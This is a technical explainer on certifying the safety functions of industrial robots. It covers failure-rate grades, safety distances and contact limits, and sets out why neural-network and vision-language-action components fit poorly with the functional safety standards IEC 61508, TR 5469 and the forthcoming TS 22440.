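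| 4 | Usually two channels, with thorough fault detection | Function still works, even if undetected faults build up | e |

The next input is each channel's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), in years. It describes a failure rate, not a guaranteed lifetime. If a hundred channels each have an MTTFD of 100 years, about one will fail dangerously each year. Under the standard, 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 is medium and 30 to 100 is high, and anything under 3 is unacceptable.

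A channel's dangerous failure rate is the sum of its components' rates, each of which is the reciprocal of that component's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD). Suppose a sensor has an MTTFD of 150 years, a controller 300 and a switch 100. The channel's rate is 1/150 + 1/300 + 1/100 = 0.02 failures per year, which is an MTTFD of 50 years. Contactors wear out with use, so their makers state how many operations it takes for 10% of them to fail dangerously. The designer uses the expected number of operations per year to convert this figure into an MTTFD in years.

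Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. For example, a controller can compare two signals from the same emergency stop button and halt the machine if they disagree. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium and 99% or more as high. Detecting a failure helps only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time. In category 2, the equipment normally has to test the function at least 100 times as often as people need it, because a fault between tests leaves them unprotected.

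The last input is resistance to common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a voltage surge or dirt in a hydraulic system, disables both channels. The designer works through a checklist of eight measures worth 100 points in total and needs at least 65. A measure earns points only if it is fully implemented. Using different technologies in the two channels earns 20 points, and keeping their wiring apart earns 15.

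This checklist can have a large effect on the reliability figure. A single channel with an MTTFD of 100 years fails dangerously about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is grade c. If an identical second channel is added, and tests always catch a failure in one channel before the other fails, only common-cause failures remain. The standard's method equates 65 points with 2% of a channel's dangerous failures having a common cause, which leaves about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or grade e. At 10%, the rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the grade would drop to d. Hauke and colleagues point out that a share of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of the second channel.

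Designers rarely have to do the full calculation. They can read the grade from a chart in ISO 13849-1 once they know the category, the diagnostic coverage and the MTTFD. The chart is based on Markov models, which calculate how a system moves between working, partly failed and failed states, with constant failure rates over 20 years of use. The standard caps the MTTFD of a channel at 100 years (2,500 in category 4) so that designers cannot make up for a weak structure with optimistic component data.

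### The grades in failures per hour

The performance levels are bands of PFHD. A parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries. IEC 62061 applies levels 1 to 3 of that scale to machinery. It once covered only electrical and electronic systems, but according to Phoenix Contact, a maker of control components, it now covers systems of any technology. DIN (2025) lists the 2021 edition with a 2024 amendment as current.

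| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL in the same range | Mean time between dangerous failures at the upper limit, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

These rates are small for one machine but add up across a fleet. Suppose a company runs 1,000 aisle robots for 4,000 hours a year each, and the stopping function on every robot only just reaches grade d. The company should expect about four dangerous failures a year. Each one leads to an injury only if somebody needs the function before anyone notices that it has failed.

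### Adding up an emergency stop

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a worked example of an emergency stop, published by Siemens, as a reference. Someone presses a button, a safety controller reads it, and two monitored contactors cut the power. The designer finds the PFHD of each subsystem and adds them, because a dangerous failure in any one subsystem disables the whole function. The figures below are in billionths of a failure per hour (10⁻⁹).

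| Subsystem | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency stop button | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation: safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | about 7.4 | about 12.4 |

Under ISO 13849-1, the total dangerous failure rate is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous use. This is slightly below, and therefore better than, the range for grade e, but the function is rated e because there is no higher grade. The controller contributes about two-thirds of the total, so buying better contactors would barely change it.

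The two standards give quite different figures for the same hardware. The contactors' figure is five times worse under IEC 62061, probably in large part because that calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous failures have a common cause. The button's figure is almost eight times better, perhaps because ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD. Both totals meet the top machinery rating, PL e or SIL 3, so the difference has no practical effect here, but it does suggest that the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact digits.

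When a supplier gives a grade but no PFHD, Hauke and colleagues describe a fallback rule that assumes each subsystem lies in the middle of its grade's band on a logarithmic scale. For grade d, the middle is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. Three such subsystems add up to about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still grade d, but a fourth raises the total to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is grade c. The aisle robot's scanner, controller and contactors could therefore all be grade d and still give a grade d function. If the integrator added a grade d radio link between them, the function would drop to grade c unless the supplier could provide a low enough PFHD.

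### Faults that cannot be counted

The failures added up so far are all random hardware faults, such as contacts welding shut or chips burning out. Each happens at an unpredictable moment, but the rate across thousands of parts is fairly steady, so engineers can count failures and predict the average rate.

Systematic faults have a definite cause in the design, manufacturing, operating procedures or documentation. A software error is the typical example. If a programmer writes "greater than" instead of "less than" in the code that checks the scanner's distance reading, every robot with that code has the same fault from its first day. The fault will appear whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, and replacing the controller with an identical one doesn't remove it. A second channel doesn't help either if it runs the same code.

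Hardware can have systematic faults too. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two ordinary industrial controllers in a two-channel circuit that both fail when the supply voltage is too high. Another example is a hydraulic valve that sticks because it has stayed in one position too long and fine dirt has settled in the gap around its moving part. The designer can prevent this by choosing a strong return spring and having the machine switch the valve regularly, for instance at least every eight hours.

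Since nobody can assign a meaningful failure rate to a programmer's mistake, the standard prescribes how the development team must work. The team writes a specification of the safety function, and ideally someone outside the project checks it for gaps and contradictions. The programmers design the software in modules, code and test each one, test them together and validate the whole against the specification. They also document each version and analyse the effects of every later change. In operation, the system must control the faults that remain, for example by monitoring whether the program runs its steps in the right order.

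The grade depends on this work as well as on the arithmetic. Hauke and colleagues explain that a safety function can't have a higher grade than its weakest subsystem, even if the sum of the failure rates is low enough. Suppose the aisle robot's controller has a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁹, but its maker developed the software only to the requirements for grade d. The stopping function then can't be graded above d, however reliable the circuits are. The rule is sensible, but while failure data support the hardware figure, the software half of the grade rests on a judgement that a careful process leaves few serious errors.

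### How the robot stops

The designer also has to choose how the machine stops. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which are unrelated to the circuit categories in ISO 13849-1.

- **Stop category 0** removes power from the motors immediately. The machine coasts or its brakes bring it to a halt.
- **Stop category 1** keeps the power on while the motors slow the machine in a controlled way, then removes it.
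- **Stop category 2** slows the machine in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, so it is the easiest to certify. But if the aisle robot is carrying a box at full speed, abrupt braking could throw the box off. A category 1 stop avoids this, provided that the electronics controlling the deceleration work. A category 2 stop suits an arm that pauses whenever a worker comes near, because the arm can resume without restarting its motors. During the pause, the controller has to monitor the standstill and cut the power if the arm moves. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

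All of this assumes that the robot is safe once the power is off. That is true of a wheeled platform on a level floor, but a walking humanoid would fall over.

### Keeping people far enough away

Even a perfectly reliable stop takes time, and a person keeps moving while the machine slows down. ISO 13855 therefore gives a minimum distance between a protective device, such as a light curtain, and the hazard. A light curtain is a row of light beams that signals the controller when someone interrupts it. The formula that many engineers still use is

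S = K × T + C

where S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it detects them. K is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand. If the hand speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, but the result can't be less than 500.

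Consider an ordinary arm on a fixed base behind a light curtain. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds and the safety controller, with its input module, in at most 50. Both are in line with the values that Ding and colleagues report for their equipment. Assume that the arm takes another 400 milliseconds to stop, so T is 0.461 seconds. If the curtain can detect objects 30 millimetres wide, the usual allowance is C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. The hand speed gives 2,000 × 0.461 + 128 = 1,050 millimetres. This is over 500, so the designer can use the walking speed instead:

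S = 1,600 × 0.461 + 128 ≈ 866 millimetres

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the current edition, which replaced the 2010 edition in 2024, as S = K × T + DDS + Z. DDS replaces C. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade magazine, the designer determines DDS by considering whether people could reach over, through or under the protective field. Z covers effects such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken with age. If reaching through the curtain is still the worst case and Z is 40 millimetres, the distance grows from 866 to 906 millimetres. A low curtain that a tall worker can lean over could need a much greater distance.

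Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 millimetres to the safety distance, so the stopping time needs to be accurate. Pilz advises designers who measure it to use the highest of ten measurements. The result depends on the load and on how far the arm is extended. Hartmann and colleagues report that, for robots with no function to limit their stopping time or distance, ISO 10218-1:2025 requires the manufacturer to supply stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension.

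The formula protects only people who walk. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone who runs through the curtain at 3 metres per second covers about 1.4 metres before the arm stops, and would reach the arm while it is still moving.

### When the robot and the person both move

The aisle robot shares its workspace with people and moves towards them, so a fixed light curtain doesn't suit it. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors continuously measure the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the robot before the distance becomes too short. ISO 10218-2:2025 gives the formulas for industrial robot applications in a binding annex.

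The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers moving hazards, adding a term, SM, for the distance the hazard travels before it stops. Suppose the platform drives at its maximum of 1.5 metres per second, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the brakes slow the platform by 1.5 metres per second every second. Braking takes 1 second, so T is 1.1 seconds. The platform travels 0.15 metres before it starts to brake and 0.75 metres while braking, which gives an SM of 0.9 metres. In the same time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres. The scanner therefore has to detect the person at least 2.66 metres away, plus the allowances DDS and Z.

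At half the speed, braking takes half a second. The platform travels about 0.26 metres and the person 0.96, so the required distance falls to 1.22 metres plus allowances. Monitoring therefore works better with several zones than with a single stop line. If the robot slows when someone is 4 metres away, it can keep working while they pass at 2 metres, whereas at full speed it would have to stop.

### When contact is allowed

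When a task requires a person to work within reach of a moving robot arm, the designer can use power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066 set contact limits for 29 regions of the body, and Hartmann and colleagues found that ISO 10218-2:2025 kept them unchanged.

The limits differ for quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something and the person can't pull away, and transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that can recoil. For the hand and the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons of clamping force and twice that in an impact. For the face, it allows 65 newtons of clamping force and makes no allowance for impacts.

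There are separate limits on pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat surface. A force of 140 newtons spread over 1 square centimetre is within the limit for the back of the hand, about 200 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force on half that area is well over it. Rounded edges and soft covers can therefore bring a robot within the limits without slowing it down.

The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The force limits come from a separate review of published research. Using the onset of pain as the criterion leaves some margin before injury, at least for people like the volunteers. The experiments provide little evidence about children or frail older people, who might meet a similar robot in a supermarket or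 a care home.

ISO/TS 15066 also shows how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring, and assumes that the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact. This gives

v = F / √(μ × k)

where F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ combines the mass of the body part, m₁, with the effective mass of the robot, m₂, as μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. Suppose the moving parts of the aisle robot's arm weigh 20 kilograms. The effective mass is half of that plus the load, so with a 10-kilogram box it is 20 kilograms. The reduced mass is then 13.3 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000), or just under 0.5 metres per second. With an empty gripper it rises to about 0.6.

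These speeds are slow for industrial work. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that separation monitoring or a physical barrier will often be better where the robot has to move faster. The calculation is only a starting point, because the 2025 edition also requires the integrator to measure the actual forces and pressures on the finished application.

### What the figure leaves out

PFHD describes how often the protective function breaks down, but not how well it protects people when it works as designed. If a fitter mounts the light curtain 300 millimetres too close to the arm, the PFHD stays the same, although a worker can now reach the arm before it stops. The same applies to a scanner that detects legs at ankle height while the robot's arm sticks out at head height. Validation should catch mistakes like these, because a test team can compare the installation with the distances the standard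 requires.

Such a gap is much harder to catch when the aisle robot relies on its vision network to detect people. Suppose the camera and computer have a PFHD within grade e, and the robot meets a crouching worker three times in each eight-hour shift. If the network misses one crouching worker in a thousand, it will make a dangerous error about 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, even if no component fails. That is about 3,750 times the upper limit for grade e. None of the four inputs to the PFHD measures these errors, so the integrator would have to find the miss rate by testing the network.

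## Why learned components do not fit the existing standards

A person detector that misses one crouching worker in a thousand falls far short of grade d, however good its hardware is. The aisle robot's detector is a neural network that learned from labelled images, so it violates several assumptions behind the functional safety measures that an integrator might apply if they treated the miss as a software error. Those measures come mainly from IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, and suit programs that engineers write from a specification.

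The fullest official account of the problem is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information and advice but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, explain that the drafters of TR 5469 worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508.

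### Requirements that someone can write in full

Work on a safety function starts with a specification. For a laser scanner, an engineer can write that the platform must stop when an object at least 70 millimetres wide enters a marked zone. For the person detector, the equivalent is "stop for every person", which requires defining a person in terms of pixels. TR 5469 gives the example of pedestrians, where the definition would have to anticipate cases such as someone in a wheelchair. In the aisle, it would have to cover workers who are crouching, lying down, half hidden by a rack or carrying a box that hides their chest.

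To build a network that detects people, developers collect images, mark the people in them and choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors during training. They don't write a definition of a person. According to TR 5469, their choices of images, labels and loss function take the place of the specification. If the images include nobody kneeling in dark overalls, the requirement to detect such a person is missing. An outside reviewer can find a gap in a written specification by reading it, but to find this one would have to notice what is absent from perhaps a hundred thousand images.

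Standards can partly accommodate learned components by specifying measurements. Standards for protective sensors, such as IEC 61496, break person detection down into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. This suits a network that estimates the distance to each point in an image, because a test team can check its output against distances measured with a tape. It helps much less with a network that has to decide whether a dark shape beside a rack is a person.

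### Code that engineers can trace and cover with tests

IEC 61508-3 calls for traceability, meaning that engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In the scanner's software, the rule to stop when someone is closer than 2.66 metres might be a single line of code, which a tester can check at 2.65 and 2.67 metres. The person detector has no line for crouching workers, because all its parameters together produce every output. TR 5469 adds that if developers include certain images to reduce one risk, nobody can test the effect of those images separately.

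Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run, is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with few or no branches. A single picture of an empty aisle could therefore achieve 100% statement coverage without providing any evidence of how the network responds to people. Coverage still works for the software libraries that do the arithmetic.

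Testers can try to cover the conditions instead. If the team describes the aisle by five levels of light, five kinds of clothing, four postures, four distances, three degrees of concealment and two types of floor, there are 2,400 combinations. Pairwise testing needs only 25 well-chosen combinations to include every pair of values, such as crouching with dark clothing. But those 25 may not include crouching, dark clothing and low sun together, which could be what causes the miss. Covering every set of three values takes at least 100 combinations, and each one can still appear in countless images. TR 5469 suggests pairwise coverage for moderately demanding requirements and leaves engineers to set a stricter standard for the most demanding ones.

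The word "validation" can also mislead. In machine learning, it means checking during training whether the network has stopped improving, so a supplier who describes a network as validated may not have shown that it is suitable for any particular aisle.

### Faults that engineers can find and remove

If written code contains a systematic error, such as a wrong comparison sign, a programmer can find the line, correct it and repeat the affected tests. A neural network's error sometimes has an equally definite cause, such as an incorrect label, which a developer can also correct. TR 5469 lists incorrect labels as one of the main sources of error in training. Often, though, no single image or parameter explains why a detector missed a worker.

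When a network fails to detect crouching workers, engineers usually add pictures of crouching workers and retrain it, which can change parameters throughout the network. Suppose the new version misses one crouching worker in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, but misses people standing in orange vests more often. The team would discover this increased hazard only by running new tests.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network for a specific task, makes all earlier proofs and validation obsolete. An integrator therefore can't buy a validated detector, train it on pictures of the local aisle and still rely on the supplier's validation. The integrator loses less if the supplier hands over the test images, because it can then rerun the tests on the retrained detector overnight.

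### Similar inputs that give similar outputs

To test a scanner, engineers divide its possible inputs, such as distances, into groups that the scanner should treat alike. They test a few inputs from each group and assume that the scanner handles the rest the same way. TR 5469 lists this technique as applicable to AI, but the results support a weaker conclusion for a learned component, because two images that look identical to a person can produce different outputs.

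Researchers have changed neural networks' outputs by altering images too slightly for people to notice, and by putting stickers on physical objects. Few people have a motive to attack an aisle robot this way, but TR 5469 warns that ordinary sensor noise or a hardware failure might also shift the output considerably. A network can also assign a high confidence score to a wrong output, so the integrator can't rely on a low score to reveal a miss.

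For demanding applications, TR 5469 suggests calculating a maximum safe radius, the limit below which no change to an image can alter the network's output. The report describes this as an emerging discipline. Even a good result would cover only small changes in pixel values, and a worker kneeling down changes the image far more than that.

Random hardware faults, the traditional concern of functional safety, may be less of a problem. TR 5469 cites studies in which deep networks were rarely vulnerable to soft errors, which are temporary faults such as a flipped bit in memory.

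### A design that stays frozen after release

Functional safety requires engineers to reassess a design whenever they change it. Freezing the network's parameters prevents unassessed changes to the network, but the aisle keeps changing. TR 5469 describes two ways a frozen network can become unsafe.

In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for instance because the season changes or a technician installs a newer camera. In concept drift, the correct answer changalthough the inputs look the same. Suppose developers trained a network to signal "too close" when someone is 2.66 metres away, and the site later raises the platform's maximum speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second. With the same brakes and response time, the required distance grows to about 3.8 metres, so the network now signals only when the person is already more than a metre too close. The change would also make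 a scanner's setting wrong, but an engineer can read that setting and correct it.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508-3 dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard classes AI as not recommended above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Grade d corresponds to SIL 2, so the person detector falls in the range where AI is not recommended. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify the choice during safety planning and agree it with the assessor.

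The entry is also narrower than the summary suggests. In the annex to TR 5469 that reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3, it is called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It is listed among the techniques for software architecture and seems to concern AI that corrects faults in a running system, rather than a network that finds people in images. A developer could argue that the entry doesn't apply to the person detector, but this would help little. The detector would still have trouble with the requirements for coding standards and formal verification, which are both very hard to apply to trained models, according to the annex.

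A third edition is close, and according to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), it introduces software technology classes to clarify how the scope of Part 1 treats AI. In the draft of Part 1 that BSI published, the standard applies to class I in the normal way, and to class II only with additional requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft offers no such route for class III algorithms, although developers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs them. The corresponding clause in the draft of Part 3 is less clear because it lists classes II and III without stating the conditions for either.

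The new edition would therefore replace a single discouraging table entry with conditions for acceptance. IEC scheduled the vote on Part 7 to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the whole edition as expected in early 2027.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

The classes come from TR 5469, which sorts AI by how a system uses it and by whether known methods can make it safe enough. The usage levels run from A1 to D. The examples in the table are possible uses on the aisle robot.

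| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network detects a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | A network warns technicians that the scanner window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps write the code that decides when to stop |
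| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make such decisions | An AI tool helps write the code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned route planner takes the robot past more people |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated, so that it has no effect on it | A network reads box labels for the stock list |

AI belongs to class I if developers can build and review it entirely under existing functional safety standards, as with a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. It belongs to class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently, and to class III if no such methods are known. One component can contain elements from several classes. For example, the libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be class I, while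 the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing principles plus additional requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Existing principles apply | Existing principles apply | Existing principles apply |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development; it may continue learning in operation only at level D.

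To place the person detector in class II, its developer has to show that suitable additional methods exist. TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties such as robustness, finds methods that establish them and sets acceptance criteria. Four questions apply to the data:

- Do the data include every hazardous scenario from the risk assessment, such as a worker crouching in the aisle?
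- Do they include the reasonable variations of each scenario, such as different clothing and light?
- Are there enough examples of each, and are they diverse enough?
- Does the network give stable results for images that a person would regard as the same case?

The questions in TR 5469 are good, but it doesn't specify how many images are enough or how many misses are acceptable. Two competent developers could work through the same questions for the same detector and reach opposite conclusions.

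### Three components of the aisle robot

TR 5469 provides a close precedent for the person detector in one of its worked examples, a mobile platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network, which estimates the distance to each point in view. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional picture, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, sends a stop signal to the motor. TR 5469 assigns the network to level A1 and class II, and leaves the surrounding software to existing standards.

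The aisle robot's detector is also level A1 if the integrator relies on it to stop the platform, but Class II is harder to justify. The example analyses only one property, verifiability, and states that the same analysis applies to the others. Its criteria for verifiability include test plans and "predetermined stopping criteria", but it gives no values for them. In addition, the warehouse network measures distance, which is easier to specify than recognising people.

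The box locator guides the arm to the box. It isn't part of a safety function, but an error could send the arm towards a worker and make the protective stop act more often. In TR 5469, the example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. The integrator could try to argue for level D by designing the arm's protective stop for constant demand. A category 3 circuit would suit this better than category 2, which requires tests to be much more frequent than demands. The box locator could then make the stop act more often without making it less reliable.

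A network that reads box labels and sends them to the stock system is level D, as long as it runs on separate hardware or is otherwise isolated. Its maker can update it or let it keep learning without affecting any safety function.

These classifications apply only if the robot has three separate networks. The aisle robot as first described has one network that identifies boxes, racks and people. In that design the whole network is level A1, and retraining it to recognise a new type of box could change how well it detects people. Splitting the network takes some extra computing power, but the integrator then does not have to repeat the safety tests every time the boxes change.

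### The specification meant to follow TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. They began with a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but that project ended in May 2024 and three parts replaced it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1, which sets the requirements, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2, which gives guidance. Part 3 contains examples of application.

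The draft scopes cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The planned contents include terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. Part 1 is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards, so the integrator would still need ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 for the scanner, wiring and contactors. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

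Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) still described the specification as under development and found no existing standard for integrating AI into safety-critical systems. The draft of IEC 61508-1 relies on TS 22440 for everything in class II, so if its new edition appears first, a developer of a person detector will have a standard that points to unpublished requirements. The draft scopes also don't include a maximum miss rate, which is the number this developer needs most.

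### What road-vehicle standards add

Carmakers faced a similar problem earlier, because their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with harm caused by malfunctions, but a car's camera system can fail to detect a pedestrian even when every part is working. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Simkin (2021) summarises the causes it addresses as inadequate specification of what the vehicle should do, and inadequate specification or performance of the electronic elements that do it.

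Either cause could explain the missed worker. The specification is inadequate if it doesn't require the robot to stop for crouching people. If it does, but the network misses them when low sun shines through the loading door, the performance is inadequate. Under ISO 21448, the low sun is a triggering condition. Engineers look for such conditions, then change the design or restrict the robot's use to remove the ones that lead to harm. For the aisle robot, the cheapest solution might be a blind over the loading door. Engineers also use testing and field experience to search for hazardous situations nobody has thought of.

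ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies this thinking to AI development. It covers subjects from safety requirements and data quality to testing and the evidence for a safety argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the general effect as shifting attention from the implementation to the data and tools. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) shows how engineers can derive requirements for an AI component from a SOTIF analysis, using the example of a module that detects whether a car is inside its permitted area.

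An engineer could do the same for the aisle robot. The analysis identifies low sun and crouching workers, so one requirement might be to detect a crouching person who is at least half visible, from 3 metres away, with the sun shining into the camera. A second would require the training and test images to include such scenes. A third would set a maximum miss rate. If the robot meets a crouching worker three times in eight hours and the engineer wants no more than 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour, the upper limit for grade d, the detector may miss about one such worker in 375,000.

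This last requirement exposes a weakness in ISO/PAS 8800. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that it assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Robots have the same gap. Grade d limits only breakdowns of the safety function, and the engineer chose to apply that limit to detection errors.

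SOTIF's method of looking for harm that occurs without a fault transfers well to robots, as does the practice of writing requirements for data. The risk grades don't transfer, because ISO 26262's scale is not interchangeable with performance levels. Field experience is also harder to gather for robots, because a carmaker can learn from many thousands of similar vehicles, while an integrator may build three robots for one warehouse. But the warehouse operator can change the lighting, repaint the floor and decide who may enter, which gives the integrator an advantage no carmaker has.

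### Models that turn instructions into motion

The person detector at least has one task and an output that a tester can mark right or wrong. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts: a visual encoder that converts the images into numbers, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that generates commands such as joint speeds. Developers first train the model on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate demonstrations of robots performing tasks. One major collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

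With such a model, a worker could tell the aisle robot to take the blue box to station four without anyone programming the route or the grasp. The assumptions of functional safety then fail more seriously. Nobody can list every instruction a worker might give, so the task specification is open-ended. The model may also have no separate person detector. If it avoids people, it learned to do so from the demonstrations, and a tester can't inspect an intermediate result to check whether it detected the worker.

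Many of these models produce a sequence of movements from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but delays the response to new images. If each sequence lasts half a second, a platform driving at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.75 metres before the model responds. Li and colleagues also warn that errors can compound over a long task. For example, a slightly wrong grasp can tilt the box, which can then block the camera's view of the aisle.

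Filters designed for chatbots give little protection when used on robots. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that checking text does not verify whether a movement is physically safe, and that a harmless instruction can lead to a dangerous action. For example, a robot told to "clear the aisle quickly" could hurt someone kneeling there.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 robot models, including VLA models, against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to be strong in a few areas and weak in the rest. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers checked against expert opinion. The assessment was deliberately conservative, so it may have missed some capabilities. Still, the results give an integrator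 little reason to trust any of these models with people's safety.

Under TR 5469, a VLA model that alone decides whether to stop for people would be level A1. It probably belongs in class III for now, because developers have no accepted way to specify or verify its behaviour. TR 5469 offers no route to acceptance for that combination.

### The case for keeping learning outside the safety function

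Many safety engineers would reply that none of this requires new standards, because a learned component can be unpredictable as long as a conventional device protects people. Official guidance has taken this approach before. Becker and colleagues noted in 2021 that ISO/IEC TR 24028, a report on trustworthy AI, dealt with safety-critical functions only by referring to classic devices such as light barriers. Level D in TR 5469 is based on the same reasoning.

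Flehmig and colleagues give a worked example from shipping. When a ship takes on compressed hydrogen, their AI system estimates the size of any leak and predicts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. An independent emergency shutdown on a conventional controller triggers when the gas reaches its flammable limit. They therefore classify the AI as level D. This classification is debatable, because the system is meant to make shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469 uses a change in demand on a safety system to illustrate level C. But their main argument holds, because a wrong forecast can't prevent the shutdown.

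This view is largely right for collisions between the aisle robot's platform and people. A laser scanner near the floor can detect a crouching worker's feet, and the integrator can buy one with a known grade and PFHD. The network then does not need a miss rate as low as one in 375,000. An integrator who has this option should take it, and it is also the most realistic way to use a VLA model near people today.

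The argument is weaker where no conventional device can detect the danger. A scanner near the floor doesn't detect a worker leaning through the rack into the arm's path. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may not be able to handle data such as images reliably. The protection can also be so restrictive that the learned component becomes pointless. In a busy aisle, a robot that stops whenever anything comes within 2.66 metres would hardly move.

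Some harm also happens after the robot has stopped or driven away. Suppose a VLA model puts a 10-kilogram box on the edge of a high shelf, and the box falls on someone an hour later. The scanner, controller and brakes all worked, and nobody was near the robot when it made the mistake. To prevent this injury, the integrator would need either a shelf that holds a badly placed box or evidence that the model places boxes properly.

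## Putting a conventional safety system around a learned controller

Engineers who want to use a learned controller and still certify the robot's protective stop usually separate the two. The learned controller outputs a movement command. A runtime monitor, a separate component simple enough to verify, checks whether the robot could still stop safely after starting that movement. If it could, the command goes to the motors unchanged; otherwise, the monitor switches to a trusted fallback, which for the aisle robot is a controlled stop. Engineers do this to keep the learned controller at usage level D of TR 5469, where it can't affect the safety function.

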